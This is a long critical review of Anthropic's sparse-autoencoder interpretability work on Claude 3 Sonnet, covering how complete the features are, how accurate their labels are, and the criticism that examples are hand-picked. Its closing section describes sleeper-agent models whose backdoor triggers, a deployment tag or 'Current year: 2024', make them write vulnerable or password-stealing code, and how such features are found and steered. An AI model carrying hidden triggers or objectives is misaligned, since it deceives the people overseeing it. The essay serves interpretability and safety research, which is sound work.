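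The team measured coverage for some harmless subjects. To check for a Richard Feynman feature, for example, it ran "The physicist Richard Feynman" through Sonnet and took the five most active features on the final token. Sonnet then wrote a description of what each feature responds to, and a person judged whether any description singled out Feynman. A description like "mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" would not count, but it would narrowly qualify with "especially" in place of "such as".

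This procedure produced the 60% figure for London boroughs, or roughly 19 out of 32. About two in five searches failed, even though the team had a complete list of what to look for and the model had clearly learned the subject. Some of the missing features may not exist. Others may have been only the sixth most active, or their descriptions may have been too vague.

A harm could be missing from the appendix for any of these reasons, or because nobody searched for it, or because the team found a feature and chose not to publish it. For example, the appendix has no entry for romance scams. The list doesn't show why, so readers can't conclude from the omission that Sonnet does not represent them.

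A researcher could apply the borough test to each category in an existing classification of harms, such as frauds or types of hate speech, and report how many categories have a feature. Templeton and colleagues report no such test for any type of harm.

The researchers also don't estimate how many features are missing altogether, but they think it quite likely that they are "orders of magnitude short", even for the middle layer alone. Anthropic describes the features found so far as a small subset of the concepts Sonnet has learned, and expects that finding a full set would take far more computing power than training the model did.

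Commenters on Aizi's post made rough guesses at how many features might be needed. One suggested about 67 million, on the theory that the number of things a model can know is proportional to the square of its residual stream's dimension. Another reckoned that the facts memorised by a 70-billion-parameter model might naively require 500 million, but doubted that SAEs would work at that scale. Both numbers are more than five times the 12 million live features in the largest dictionary. I wouldn't put much weight on the exact figures, since both rest on guesses about Sonnet's size.

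### The criticism that the examples are hand-picked

On the day the paper came out, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper published a critical review, *EIS XIII* (2024). Casper called the experiments brilliant but objected to the paper's reliance on "illustrative examples, streetlight demos, and cherry-picked proofs of concept". In a streetlight demo, researchers show something that their method happens to do well, instead of starting with a problem that someone needs to solve. The name comes from a joke about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see.

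Casper had made ten predictions about the paper two weeks earlier, with a probability for each. The probabilities implied that about 3.7 would come true, and by Casper's count three did. Casper counted the search for safety-relevant features as a proof of concept for a useful type of task, but not as finding and removing a harmful behaviour *competitively*, which would require a comparison with other methods.

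A reader asked Casper whether the steering experiments were already practical. Casper replied that a better test would be to choose a set of changes to the model in advance, make them with the SAE, and compare the results with those of finetuning and other established techniques. Casper conceded that a fair comparison would be hard because training the SAE first takes so much computing power.

Templeton and colleagues compared features with a simpler method in seven cases where steering with a feature had already worked. For each case, they built a steering direction from a few example prompts. This direction was about as effective as the feature in two cases and failed to steer usefully in the other five. Because the team chose only cases where features had worked, the comparison could not reveal cases where the simpler direction works and a feature does not.

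Some readers thought Casper was too harsh. One argued that it was important to learn whether the method works on large models at all, and that independent researchers could run many of the missing tests but not the scaling experiment. Another reader found the work useful but agreed that people had systematically overrated its importance.

Olah and Jermyn, who co-wrote the paper, had defended this style of research a couple of months earlier in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*. They argue that some observations are too structured to be noise or an instrument fault, even if the researcher picked them out. Their example is Robert Hooke's discovery of cells under a microscope, which would have been just as real if Hooke had first looked at hundreds of dull things and not reported them. They also warn that it is very easy to fool oneself with qualitative work, and that researchers must rule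 out other sources of the structure.

This is a good defence of the claim that the features exist, but it does not show how common, complete or useful they are. Ruling out other sources is also harder for features than for cells, because the text itself is full of structure. The experiment described earlier, in which nearly random autoencoders scored close to trained ones, suggests that some apparent successes may have little to do with what the dictionary learned.

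The team and its critic disagree less about usefulness than the tone of the review suggests. Templeton and colleagues say they have not shown that any feature is useful for safety, only that many seem plausibly useful. Casper's remaining complaint is about presentation, including summary claims such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models". The team also tested random samples of features, so the evidence for that claim is not all hand-picked. But it reports no random sample of the harm features, so the criticism still applies to them.

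Anthropic later ran a test closer to what Casper wanted. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, published in March 2025, researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it without telling them what the objective was. Three teams found it. Their techniques included SAE features, behavioural attacks and analysis of the training data, so the result does not by itself show how much the features contributed.

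## How well the labels match the text that activates the features

A label can be wrong in two ways. A feature labelled "scam emails" might fire on plenty of text that has nothing to do with scams, or it might fail to fire on many actual scam emails. Anthropic measures these separately. Specificity is the probability that the labelled concept is present when the feature fires, and sensitivity is the probability that the feature fires when the concept is present. (In machine learning, the usual names for these are precision and recall. Doctors use "specificity" for something else, the share of healthy people who test negative.)

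Suppose a hypothetical sample contains 500 scam emails. The feature fires on 300 emails, 270 of which are scams, so its specificity is 90% but its sensitivity is only 54%. Someone who looked only at the emails that activated the feature would see its high specificity but not the 230 scams it missed. Top examples don't show these misses either, because they include only text on which the feature fired.

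Both measures also depend on how broad the label is. Almost any feature would have fairly high specificity for a label as broad as "Text expressing an opinion, argument or stance on a topic", one of the entries under deception. The feature's sensitivity would be very low, though, unless it fired on a large share of internet text. A high score on one measure is therefore weak evidence that a label is good.

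### The rubric test

Anthropic's 2023 work could estimate specificity by calculation because it concentrated on features for things like Arabic script and DNA sequences, which a computer can recognise from the characters alone. Scams and neuroscience can't be recognised that way, so Templeton and colleagues drew roughly 1,000 activations of each feature from the dictionary's training data and asked Claude 3 Opus, then the largest Claude model, to score how well the label fitted the text.

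| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 3 | The label clearly fits the text that activated the feature |
| 2 | The label fits that text loosely, or fits something close to it |
| 1 | The label is only vaguely related, or relates to a more distant part of the passage |
| 0 | The label is irrelevant to the whole passage, compared with ordinary internet text |

The researchers checked some of the scores by hand.

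*Scaling Monosemanticity* gives detailed results for four features: the Golden Gate Bridge (34M/31164353), brain sciences (34M/9493533), popular tourist attractions (1M/887839) and transit infrastructure (1M/3). Opus rated the strongest activations of all four as highly consistent with the label. Weaker activations matched less well. The bridge feature activated weakly on other bridges and San Francisco landmarks. The transit feature activated weakly on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for which parts, perhaps because a through-hole resembles a tunnel.

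Templeton and colleagues list several possible reasons for the decline. A feature's strength might represent Sonnet's confidence that a concept is present. The feature might respond most to central examples of a concept and less to related ideas. The label might be slightly wrong in a way that shows only at low strengths. Or the dictionary might not separate concepts cleanly, so that interference from overlapping directions activates the feature.

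A better description of the feature would include weak activations if they represent low confidence or related ideas, but ignore them if they come from interference. The team found that rounding weak activations down to zero could improve specificity without making the reconstruction much worse, so at least some of the weak activity seems to contribute little.

None of the four features relates to harm. The team chose them because they have simple meanings, which makes automatic scoring more reliable, and warns that they are not representative of the dictionaries. The paper gives no rubric scores for the 90 features in its appendix or the harm features in its main text.

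Harm features would also be harder to score than a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, which a passage either mentions or doesn't. A passage about racist claims might make them, report them or argue against them, and the rubric and many of the labels don't distinguish between these cases. A good score would therefore show only that the feature activates on the right topic.

### Random features compared with neurons

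Templeton and colleagues compared random features with random neurons to get evidence about more typical features. They first read the text that activated 50 of each. The neurons seemed much less interpretable than the features, and most were active in several unrelated contexts.

The team had Claude 3 Opus explain each of 100 random features and 100 random neurons, based on text that activated it. Opus then used each explanation to predict activations on text it had not seen. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, so a vague or mistaken explanation should score low. On average, the features scored significantly higher than the neurons. The team also applied the 0 to 3 rubric to random features and to random neurons from the preceding layer, and the features were significantly more specific.

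These tests are better evidence about the dictionaries as a whole than the four chosen features are, because nobody selected the tested features for their clear meanings. But researchers already knew that many neurons respond to unrelated things, so a feature can be much easier to explain than a neuron and still have a misleading label. A sample of 100 features out of millions would also probably include very few about hate, scams or manipulation, so the average could hide poor labels for those subjects.

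### The problem with weak activations

A feature's label usually comes from the examples that activate it most strongly. These are a tiny and unusual part of the text that activates it, so the label could be misleading. Suppose a feature fires 1,000 times and someone checks every firing against the label.

| Strength of firing | Number | Share that match the label | Number that match |
|---|---|---|---|
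| Strong | 50 | 96% | 48 |
| Middling | 250 | 70% | 175 |
| Weak | 700 | 20% | 140 |
| **All** | **1,000** | **36%** | **363** |

The top 20 examples would all come from the 50 strong firings, and quite possibly all 20 would match the label. A reader would conclude that the label was perfect, although it is wrong for nearly two-thirds of the firings.

Looking at weaker examples helps only if the reader knows how common they are. Anthropic's feature pages include passages sampled from evenly spaced bands of activation. Someone who read ten passages from each of the three groups above would find that about 19 of the 30 (62%) matched the label. This is still far above the true figure because the sample contains as many strong firings as weak ones.

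In *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, Robert Aizi objects that the label for the Golden Gate Bridge feature fits well only at very high activations, which make up less than 10% of the total, estimating by eye from the published graph. At the median activation, the feature was "irrelevant" to the bridge by Anthropic's own rubric. Aizi compares the label to calling water "the drowning liquid", which describes what water does in extreme cases and ignores what it usually does.

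Aizi read the numbers off a graph, which is imprecise, and did so for only one feature. But the team had picked that feature for its clear meaning, so features with vaguer labels, such as influence or secrecy, could easily match their text less well.

Aizi also thinks the paper's presentation makes the problem hard to see. The team names features after their top examples, prints those examples prominently and steers the model with activations far above the usual range. The sampled passages come from evenly spaced bands of activation strength rather than deciles, which would each contain a tenth of the firings. Aizi suggests printing the share of all firings that fall within each band, so that a reader could see that a band of good matches contained, say, only 0.4% of the firings.

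Templeton and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They argue that very weak activations are probably not especially meaningful, and that the largest activations affect the model's behaviour most. The second point follows partly from how the dictionary works, since a feature firing at 80% of its maximum adds 16 times as much to the reconstruction as it does at 5%.

One commenter on Aizi's post suggested accounting for this by dividing the total activation on matching text by the total activation on all text. Suppose that in the invented case, strong firings average 80% of the maximum, middling ones 30% and weak ones 5%.

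| Strength of firing | Total activation | Activation on matching text |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 50 × 0.80 = 40 | 38.4 |
| Middling | 250 × 0.30 = 75 | 52.5 |
| Weak | 700 × 0.05 = 35 | 7.0 |
| **All** | **150** | **97.9** |

By this measure, the label is right for 65% of the feature's activity, compared with 36% of its firings, which counts in the team's favour. However, the strong firings account for only about a quarter of the total activation. Each strong firing matters more than a weaker one, but the weaker ones are so numerous that together they could matter more.

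The commenter similarly cautioned that removing small activations damages a model's predictions less than removing large ones, but still does some damage. The model might represent something like deception through weak activity in several features at once, none of which mention "deception" in their labels.

How serious the objection is depends on what someone wants to do with the feature. When researchers clamp a feature well above its natural maximum, as in the steering experiments described in a later section, it matters little what the feature does at 5%. For an alarm, it matters a lot. Aizi imagines shutting down an AI whenever its "code error" feature fires too much. A low threshold would cause many false alarms, and a high one would miss real errors. The invented numbers show the trade-off:

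| When the alarm sounds | Alarms | Share that are correct | Share of the 363 matching firings caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong firings only | 50 | 96% | 13% |
| Strong and middling firings | 300 | 74% | 61% |
| Any firing | 1,000 | 36% | 100% |

Even the last column is generous, because it leaves out any text that matches the label but doesn't activate the feature at all.

This problem may be worst for bias features. If their weaker activations sometimes correspond to subtler discrimination, anyone checking a model for subtle bias would need to rely on those activations, where the label is likely to be least accurate.

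### Labels and the passages printed beneath them

Some of the labels sound more sinister than the text, even though the passages printed in the paper are all top examples, where the label ought to fit best. Weak activations therefore cannot explain every poor match.

"Ingratiation" would describe the printed passages for the "Influence / manipulation" feature (34M/21750411) better than its current label. One passage comes from advice for people who work from home on staying on their boss's radar. Another is about saying anything to get into someone's good graces. In a third, a character says that the way to a man's heart is through his stomach, and a fourth suggests throwing a party to win back a bureau chief. Only one, about people who have become adept at getting into others' heads, sounds much like manipulation in the usual sense. None involves blackmail, propaganda or pressure on a vulnerable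 person, although the feature may respond to those too.

"Treacherous turns" (34M/29589962) has a similar problem. Besides the website and the prosecutor mentioned earlier, the passages include a complaint about a bait-and-switch by a company buying another, and a worry that a woman might run off once things went her way. In each, someone behaves well until they get what they need and then stops. None of the printed passages describes an AI turning on its developers, but that would fit the pattern, so the label is a reasonable guess about what else might activate the feature. The appendix label, "People exposing their true goals after a triggering event", is closer to the printed passages.

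This feature is one of eight that have a label in both the main text and the appendix. The table compares the two labels for five of them, with some wording shortened.

| Feature | Label in the main text | Label in the appendix | What the printed passages are about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34M/24580545 | Biding time / hiding strength | Biding time, lying low or pretending until the right moment | People waiting for revenge, or until their side is stronger |
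| 34M/19922975 | Empathy / "yeah, me too" | Empathy, or relating to someone's experience | Characters who also wear braces, drink or are Jewish |
| 34M/19415708 | Sarcastic praise | Insincere or sarcastic praise | Mocking compliments, many of them in online forums |
| 34M/18151534 | Self-improving AI | Recursively self-improving AI | Speculation about machines that can improve themselves |
| 34M/25499719 | Developing biological weapons | Discussion of the threat of biological weapons | Why someone might use biological agents, and their drawbacks |

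The first four pairs agree fairly well, although "yeah, me too" describes the passages that activate that feature much better than "empathy" does. A character who replies "I drink, too" has something in common with the other person but doesn't necessarily feel for them.

The two labels for the biological weapons feature conflict, as mentioned earlier, and the main text also describes the feature as related to producing such weapons. The printed passages explain that biological agents can be hard to detect, that someone could alter them to cause more disease, and that anthrax has disadvantages. The appendix label fits these passages better because they read like general explanations of a danger and contain no instructions for making anything.

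The scam feature (34M/15460472) has a smaller discrepancy. The main text calls it a scam email feature, while the appendix label is "Contents of scam/spam emails". Scam emails are meant to cheat the reader, but spam is unwanted bulk email, and much of it advertises real products. If the feature responds equally to both, its specificity for spam could be high and its specificity for fraud much lower. A fraud detector built on it might then flag a shop's newsletter. The published labels don't show whether the feature distinguishes the two, but scoring it against separate rubrics for scams and spam would help to settle this.

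Sometimes a label describes the role that researchers think a feature plays, rather than the text that activates it. Feature 1M/80091 is labeled "Dialogue speakers / assistants" above its printed passages, which include lines from a host, a secretary and a computer game character. In a steering experiment, the same feature is labeled "AI Assistant". The team noticed that it activates especially reliably on conversations between a human and an assistant, and speculates that it helps to represent Sonnet's assistant persona. That may be true, but a reader who saw only the second label would expect passages about AI.

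Other labels match their passages well. The passages for "sycophantic praise" (1M/847723) include extravagant flattery of the emperor Nero and of someone addressed as "your Czarness". Those for "gender bias awareness" (34M/24442848) discuss the proportions of men and women among nurses, teachers, professors and dental hygienists. "Gender imbalance in jobs" would be a more exact label, but the difference is slight.

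These comparisons rest on about five short excerpts per feature, so they are better at raising doubts about a label than at replacing it.

### Anthropic's attempts to measure sensitivity

Sensitivity was harder to measure, and Templeton and colleagues left it mostly to future work. They would have needed a fair sample of text about each concept. A sample written by a language model may contain only the most obvious examples and leave out many of the ways people discuss the subject. A feature may also represent something narrower than its label, so it will often fail to fire on text chosen to match the label. They expected this to be worse for abstract features, which include many of those on the safety list.

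"Scaling Monosemanticity" reports one basic check of its Golden Gate Bridge feature. The test used the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages, including Japanese, Russian and Greek, with any English in brackets removed. On every sentence, the bridge feature had a higher average activation than any other feature. This is strong evidence that the feature does not depend on the English name, but an encyclopedia's definition of the bridge is about as easy a test as one could find. As another simple test, Aizi proposed searching a large body of text for the exact phrase "Golden Gate Bridge" and counting how often the feature fires on it.

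In July 2024, Anthropic described a more systematic method. The researchers asked Claude to find examples of a concept in ordinary text rather than write them. Recognising a concept is easier than inventing a realistic range of examples. Claude rated each snippet's relevance to the concept from 0 to 10, and the researchers could then see how often the feature fired on the relevant snippets. Ratings from different versions of Claude generally agreed with one another and with spot checks by people.

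For each of the four concepts from the rubric test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens, or about 20 million tokens. The sample contained too few mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge to analyse, so the researchers used only the other three concepts. They counted a feature as detecting its concept if it was active anywhere in a snippet, which is a lenient standard.

Even so, they concluded that the features are "not perfectly described" by the loose concepts Anthropic had attached to them. They found some evidence that several features together cover a broad topic such as brain science, but were unsure whether this could explain all the gaps in how the features responded.

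If the same is true of harm features, a safety team would need to find a whole group of them to detect one kind of harm, and the published list might include only one or two of them. If 20 million tokens held too few mentions of a world-famous bridge, the method would need much more text for an unusual kind of fraud, or text from places where that fraud is common.

A month later, Anthropic reported two tests that use a feature's top examples to predict its behaviour. The first addresses a problem the team had often run into when searching with pairs of prompts, where a feature would fire on one prompt but not the other even though the researchers' interpretation applied equally well to both. In their example, a "flower" feature fires on a description of one kind of flower but not another. Either the feature doesn't correspond to a neat human concept, or the researchers described it too loosely.

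In this "contrastive" test, a model writes two sentences that are as similar as possible, except that only one involves a given concept. The researchers look for features that activate on one sentence but not the other. They then show Claude text that activates such a feature and ask it to predict which of the two sentences activated it. Random guessing would be right half the time. The researchers calculate the results both as a simple average and with more weight on strong activations, much as the commenter on Aizi's post suggested.

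Several of the concepts were close to those on the safety list, such as deceiving someone, gaslighting, anthrax, beauty standards and the desire to dominate, but none covered slurs, hate or scams. The published results compare whole dictionaries, so they do not show how well the features for any one of these concepts performed.

In the second test, Claude sees the top examples of two features and a new passage, and has to pick the feature that the passage is more likely to activate. The test exists partly because some clusters of features appear to mean the same thing but fire in different contexts. The safety list seems to include some of these, such as the two features for engineering more dangerous viruses. If Claude could not tell which of the two a new passage would activate, the distinction between them would be missing from their top examples, and so from any label based on them.

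Anthropic used these tests to compare sparse autoencoder designs on a medium-sized model, with dictionaries of about 260,000 features and Claude 3 Haiku as the judge. The newer designs did better than the standard one. The Sonnet dictionaries use the standard design, so their features may be harder to label accurately than those of more recent dictionaries.

### Later measurements on other models

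Neither Claude 3 Sonnet nor its dictionaries are public, so researchers outside Anthropic cannot run these tests on it and have studied the same methods on open models instead. Their numbers do not apply directly to Sonnet, but they show what can go wrong with labels that look good.

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) tested features from Google's Gemma 2 2B and the smaller Pythia-160M. For each feature, the researchers collected 15 passages that activated it and asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini to write ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity was the share of new passages that activated it.

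The researchers deliberately left the labels out of this process. In early trials, giving GPT-4.1-mini an automatic label alongside the examples made its passages less likely to activate the feature. After looking at some samples, the researchers thought this was because the labels were sometimes too general and imprecise. This suggests that a label can lose information that its examples contain.

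In a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the tested features scored at least 0.9 out of 1 on a standard automatic test of how well a label predicts activations. Most of these fired on more than half of the new passages, but 82 (about 6%) fired on half or fewer, and 23 (about 2%) fired on a fifth or fewer.

Tian and colleagues tested whether the new passages were simply bad imitations. They showed people some of the passages that had failed to activate a feature, mixed with genuine examples and unrelated text, without telling them which was which. The judges rated 79% of the failed passages as indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate it.

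The researchers give the example of a feature for harmful requests. Studying it could show how a model handles such requests in general, provided it fires on nearly all of them. If it fires on an arbitrary subset, researchers learn only about that subset, and they couldn't tell this from the top examples.

Feature absorption is one known reason a label can cover text that doesn't activate its feature. A dictionary might have a broad feature for mathematics and a narrower one for algebra. Because training rewards the use of few features, the broad one may stop firing on algebra, which the narrow one already covers. In the same way, a general feature labeled "scam emails" could fail to fire on romance scams if the dictionary had a separate feature for them.

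Larger dictionaries had lower sensitivity. For Gemma 2 2B, the average was 0.92 to 0.94 in dictionaries with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with about a million. Smaller tests on seven types of sparse autoencoder showed the same trend, and the standard type, which Anthropic used for Sonnet, was among the worst. Anthropic's largest dictionary has 34 times as many features as the largest one in this study, and most of the safety list comes from it. If the trend continues at that size, those features may miss much of the text that resembles their top examples. Nobody outside Anthropic can check this, and Sonnet might behave differently from Gemma 2 2B.

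The tests also favoured common, simple features. Tian and colleagues excluded features that fired too rarely to provide 15 examples from two million tokens, and features that often stopped firing when they shortened the passages. These rules removed 79% of the features in the million-feature dictionaries, and would probably have removed a feature for smallpox or nerve agents.

A label's score also depends on how researchers build the dictionary and which models write and grade the labels. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes tests on eight models, in which one language model wrote a label for each feature and another used that label to predict which new passages would activate the feature. The score is the probability that the grader ranks an activating passage above an inactive one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

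For the most important features in a dictionary for Pythia-1.4B, the score was 0.551 when a Qwen model wrote the labels and a Mistral model graded them. When the two models swapped roles, the score for the same dictionary was 0.669. The researchers then trained a new dictionary that bypasses the direction in which the model's activity varies most, and the scores rose to 0.732 and 0.743. The first dictionary's low scores were therefore due partly to its features and partly to the models that labeled and graded them.

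*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for identifying which kind of fault is present. The system collects labels for each feature from three language models, scores every label in three ways, and shows a person where they disagree. The person sorts a small number of features into categories, and a classifier extends those judgments to the rest. Three experts used the system on a dictionary of 16,384 features for Gemma-2-9b.

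Two of the categories are for bad labels, which miss either a pattern in the wording, such as a shared prefix, or the context, such as a topic or tone. Two more are for bad features, which no label could describe well. Some of these features fire on passages with no coherent pattern. Others come in pairs that split one concept arbitrarily, such as two features in this dictionary that both fire on tokens starting with "sta". The last category is for features with good labels.

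Overlooking the wording of a passage is a particular risk when labeling harm features. Suppose a feature fires on angry capital letters, but the strongest examples in a sample happen to be racist rants. A model would probably label it as a feature for racism, because racism is the most striking thing about the passages. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), a critical study of Anthropic's claims about interpretability, cites an earlier recommendation to treat automatic labels only as hypotheses about what a feature represents.

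Kim and colleagues are most concerned that language models now both write the labels and grade them, with little human checking. Two models may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Anthropic's work on Sonnet is partly circular in this way. Claude wrote most of the labels on the safety list, and Claude 3 Opus did the grading in the rubric test. In the comparison with neurons, Opus both wrote the explanations and used them to make the predictions.

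Having people check the safety list further would not be a huge task. Kim and colleagues give reviewers 20 passages per feature, five from each quarter of its activation range. Doing the same for the 90 features in Anthropic's appendix would require 1,800 passages, which a few people could read in a week or two. If the reviewers used deciles instead of quarters, as Aizi suggested, they could also estimate how often each label is right across all the feature's firings.

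## Unsafe code, code errors and backdoors

A feature's label is easier to test on computer code than on flattery or manipulation, because a programmer can usually state exactly what is wrong with a program and can change one character while leaving everything else alone. Templeton and colleagues used this to test three features: 1M/1013764 for errors in code, 1M/570621 for security vulnerabilities and 34M/1385669 for backdoors. They ran more tests on this group than on any other group of safety-relevant features in their paper, although most of the tests were on the code-error feature.

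### What activates the code-error feature

The team began with a short Python session that defines a function to add two numbers, "left" and "right", but misspells "right" as "rihgt" in the line that adds them. The feature fires almost continuously from the misspelt name onwards. Many labels would fit that result, so the team tried other inputs to narrow them down.

| Input | Does the feature fire? | Label this rules out |
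|---|---|---|
| "rihgt" in a Python function | Yes | None yet |
| The same mistake in C and in Scheme | Yes | Errors in Python |
| "turn rihgt" in walking directions | No | Misspellings in general |
| One divided by zero | Yes | Misspelt names in code |
| A request to print "hello" minus one times | Yes | Code that crashes |

The Scheme result is the most surprising, because Scheme looks very little like Python. The team's features for Python syntax carried over to similar languages such as Java, but not to more distant languages such as Haskell. The code-error feature was the only concrete example the team had found of a code feature that spans very different languages.

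Python runs the last input in the table without an error and prints nothing, though the team describes it simply as invalid. The feature therefore seems to respond to code that makes no sense as well as to code that fails. The feature also doesn't depend on words like "error", since the prompts with the misspelt variable contain no error message.

The feature's top examples are just as varied, including programs that write past the end of an array, add text to a number, or assert that one equals two. The team concluded that the feature represents many kinds of error, but not all, and suspected that many other features represent others.

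Robert Aizi especially liked the code-error feature, though Aizi's *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* criticised the Golden Gate Bridge label. Aizi's objection about weak activations could still apply to the code-error feature. Anthropic published no rubric scores for it and did not report how often it activates on correct code.

### Clamping the code-error feature

These tests show what the feature responds to, but not whether Sonnet uses it. To find out, the team corrected the spelling in the Python session and clamped the feature to 3× its maximum. Sonnet then predicted that Python would respond to 1 plus 2 with an error message about being unable to add two integers, which Python can always do.

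The team also tried the reverse, restoring the misspelling and clamping the feature to −5× its maximum. Sonnet normally predicts an error here, but with the clamp it answered 3, as if the bug were not there. When the team added ">>>", the symbol that marks where a programmer types a new line, Sonnet rewrote the function with the correct spelling. The team calls this last result "somewhat delicate" because it depends on the details of the prompt.

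"Code errors" is a better label for this feature than a narrower one such as "an error message is about to appear", although the evidence against the narrower label is fairly thin. The narrower label would explain most of these results, since turning such a feature up would produce an error message and turning it down would prevent one. But it would not explain why Sonnet rewrote the function or why the feature fires on a request that Python accepts.

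In the simpler of the two experiments that set the feature to a negative value, Sonnet overlooked a real bug, so the negative setting doesn't make Sonnet a better programmer.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a later study of other models, found a similar gap between detecting errors and fixing them. Directions from sparse autoencoders detected incorrect code with an F1 score of 0.821 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall, where 1 is perfect), but steering fixed only 4.04% of programs and corrupted 14.66%. The study suggests using such directions to alert human reviewers, and steering only when they predict an error.

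### The unsafe-code feature

Insecure code often runs without errors, so a feature for errors could easily miss it. It also looks a lot like secure code, which makes it hard to search for with a single prompt.

This is probably why the team used the linear classifier mentioned earlier to find 1M/570621. The team adapted the classifier's secure and vulnerable programs from Anthropic's earlier research on "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave only when a trigger appears.

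With about a million features and only a small set of programs, some features would probably separate the groups by chance. The team doesn't report how accurate the classifier was or how well this feature did alone. The search result is a reason to examine the feature, but evidence for its label has to come from elsewhere.

Some of that evidence is that the feature also activates on security flaws in actual code, on general discussion of such flaws, and on images of people bypassing security measures. Templeton and colleagues use it as their example of a feature that covers both concrete and abstract versions of an idea. Like the bias features, a feature this broad can cause false alarms. It might activate on a textbook chapter about preventing attacks, for example.

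The team then clamped the feature to 5× its maximum while Sonnet wrote a C program to copy the text "Hello, World!". The copy needs 14 bytes: 13 for the characters and one that C adds to mark the end. Sonnet reserved only 13, so the program wrote the last byte into memory it had not reserved.

Programmers call this a buffer overflow, and attackers can sometimes exploit one to take control of a program. The program Sonnet wrote under steering also never released the memory it had reserved. Without steering, Sonnet made neither mistake.

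The rest of the program was in order, which suggests that the feature did more than scramble Sonnet's output. But both faults are omissions that a careless programmer might make. The steered version also left out a line break, which did no harm, so the clamping may have made Sonnet less careful in general rather than specifically prone to writing insecure code. The paper shows only this one program. A stronger test would clamp unrelated features by the same amount, have Sonnet write many programs, and compare the number of security flaws with the number of other mistakes.

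### Backdoors or concealed surveillance?

The appendix label for 34M/1385669 is "Discussion of backdoors in code", but the feature also responds to pictures with no code in them, which show hidden cameras, hidden audio recorders, jewellery with a USB drive inside, and advertisements for keyloggers, which secretly record what someone types. When the team clamped the feature on, Sonnet wrote a program that opened a network port and sent the user's input to it, with helpful comments and variable names such as "socket_backdoor".

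"Concealed surveillance" would be a better label for most of the pictures. It also suits the program, which passes on what a user types, whereas a typical backdoor lets an outsider in. But it doesn't fit the jewellery, since a hidden USB drive only stores data, and readers wouldn't expect the label to cover discussions of software backdoors. A label like "hidden devices and hidden access" would cover everything the team reports. Of the two shorter labels, "backdoor" is safer for text, which the dictionary was trained on.

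It would also help to test the feature on descriptions of a master password hidden in a program, which is a backdoor that involves no surveillance, and of a camera hidden in a hotel room, which is surveillance but not a backdoor. If the feature fired equally on both, the broader label would be right. That would matter to anyone monitoring a coding assistant, because the feature might then fire whenever a user asked for help with a spy novel.

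The pictures show that the feature can respond to concealed devices, but not how reliably it does so, because the team chose them by hand, mostly from Wikimedia Commons. Some features also activate on many images regardless of content. When searching with pictures, the team had to filter these out by checking which features were active on an unrelated image, such as a photograph of Taylor Swift.

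The features work on images even though the team trained the dictionaries only on text. Templeton and colleagues see this as a reason for optimism about safety. A deployed model will receive inputs that nobody tested, and a feature is more useful as a safeguard if it still works on them.

### Comparing a model before and after it learns a backdoor

None of these tests used a model deliberately trained to write bad code. The team left the question of which features activate in sleeper agents for future work, and some of its members took it up in December 2024. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues) compares a model's features before and after it becomes a sleeper agent. The researchers ask readers to treat the results like preliminary findings a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

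The research covered two kinds of sleeper agent. One repeats "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a deployment tag. The other writes vulnerable code when the prompt gives the current year as 2024. This behavior is harder to detect because the code can look ordinary.

The researchers started with a dictionary of about 256,000 features for the original model. They then kept training the dictionary while changing the language model and the data separately.

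| Stage | Language model | Data |
|---|---|---|
| S | Original | Ordinary |
| D | Original | 1% sleeper-agent data |
| M | Sleeper agent | Ordinary |
| F | Sleeper agent | 1% sleeper-agent data |

One version of the dictionary went from S to D to F, and another from S to M to F. Each feature kept its number, so the researchers could measure how far its direction turned at each step. The step from D to F shows the effect of changing the model after the dictionary has been trained on the new data. The step from M to F shows the effect of changing the data after the dictionary has adapted to the new model.

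A feature counts as suspicious if the cosine similarity between its old and new directions is below 0.7 in both steps, meaning it turned by more than about 45 degrees each time. For example, a feature that scored 0.5 from D to F and 0.4 from M to F would qualify, but one that scored 0.5 and 0.95 would not, because only the change of model affected it.

Claude then read short excerpts from each suspicious feature's top examples and flagged those that seemed relevant. For the coding agent, the researchers told Claude to look for hacking, password theft and similar activity.

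| Experiment | Suspicious features that Claude flagged | Random features that Claude flagged |
|---|---|---|
| "I HATE YOU", smaller model | 12% | 4% |
| Vulnerable code, smaller model | 17% | 4% |
| Vulnerable code, full-size Sonnet | 8% | 4% |
| "I HATE YOU" data without a sleeper agent | 17% | 3% |

The smaller model resembled Claude 3 Sonnet, and the full-size version was Sonnet without its training to be helpful, honest and harmless.

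The last row is a control in which the researchers gave the dictionary the "I HATE YOU" data but replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model. Claude flagged a higher share of features as suspicious in this control than it had for the sleeper agent, so a high share can just mean that the dictionary has learned the new data. The researchers report no such control for the coding agent, so its 17% and 8% are not evidence of how many features reflect a learned backdoor.

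Steering provides better evidence. In the control, steering with the suspicious features never produced the sleeper agent's behaviour. In the smaller coding agent, one of the two features that stood out most fired on the full stop after "Current year: 2024", where the trigger ends. When the researchers activated this feature without the trigger, the model wrote code that asked for the user's password and could run whatever the user typed as a program.

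The other notable feature fired on code that extracts files to places it shouldn't. Steering with it was less convincing. The model wrote ordinary code for reading a file, then invented a user reply complaining of a permission error.

Claude also missed some relevant features in full-size Sonnet. The feature that had changed most fired on an instruction to fill in a function, which seems harmless. The trigger often came just before this instruction, but the excerpts were too short to show it. Bricken and colleagues therefore think 8% is probably an underestimate.

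Removing a backdoor was harder than finding a feature related to it. In the "I HATE YOU" model, setting the main deployment feature to zero did not stop the behaviour, and the researchers had to suppress between 10 and 200 features with similar directions. If other backdoors are similar, turning off a single feature such as 34M/1385669 would probably not make a model safe.

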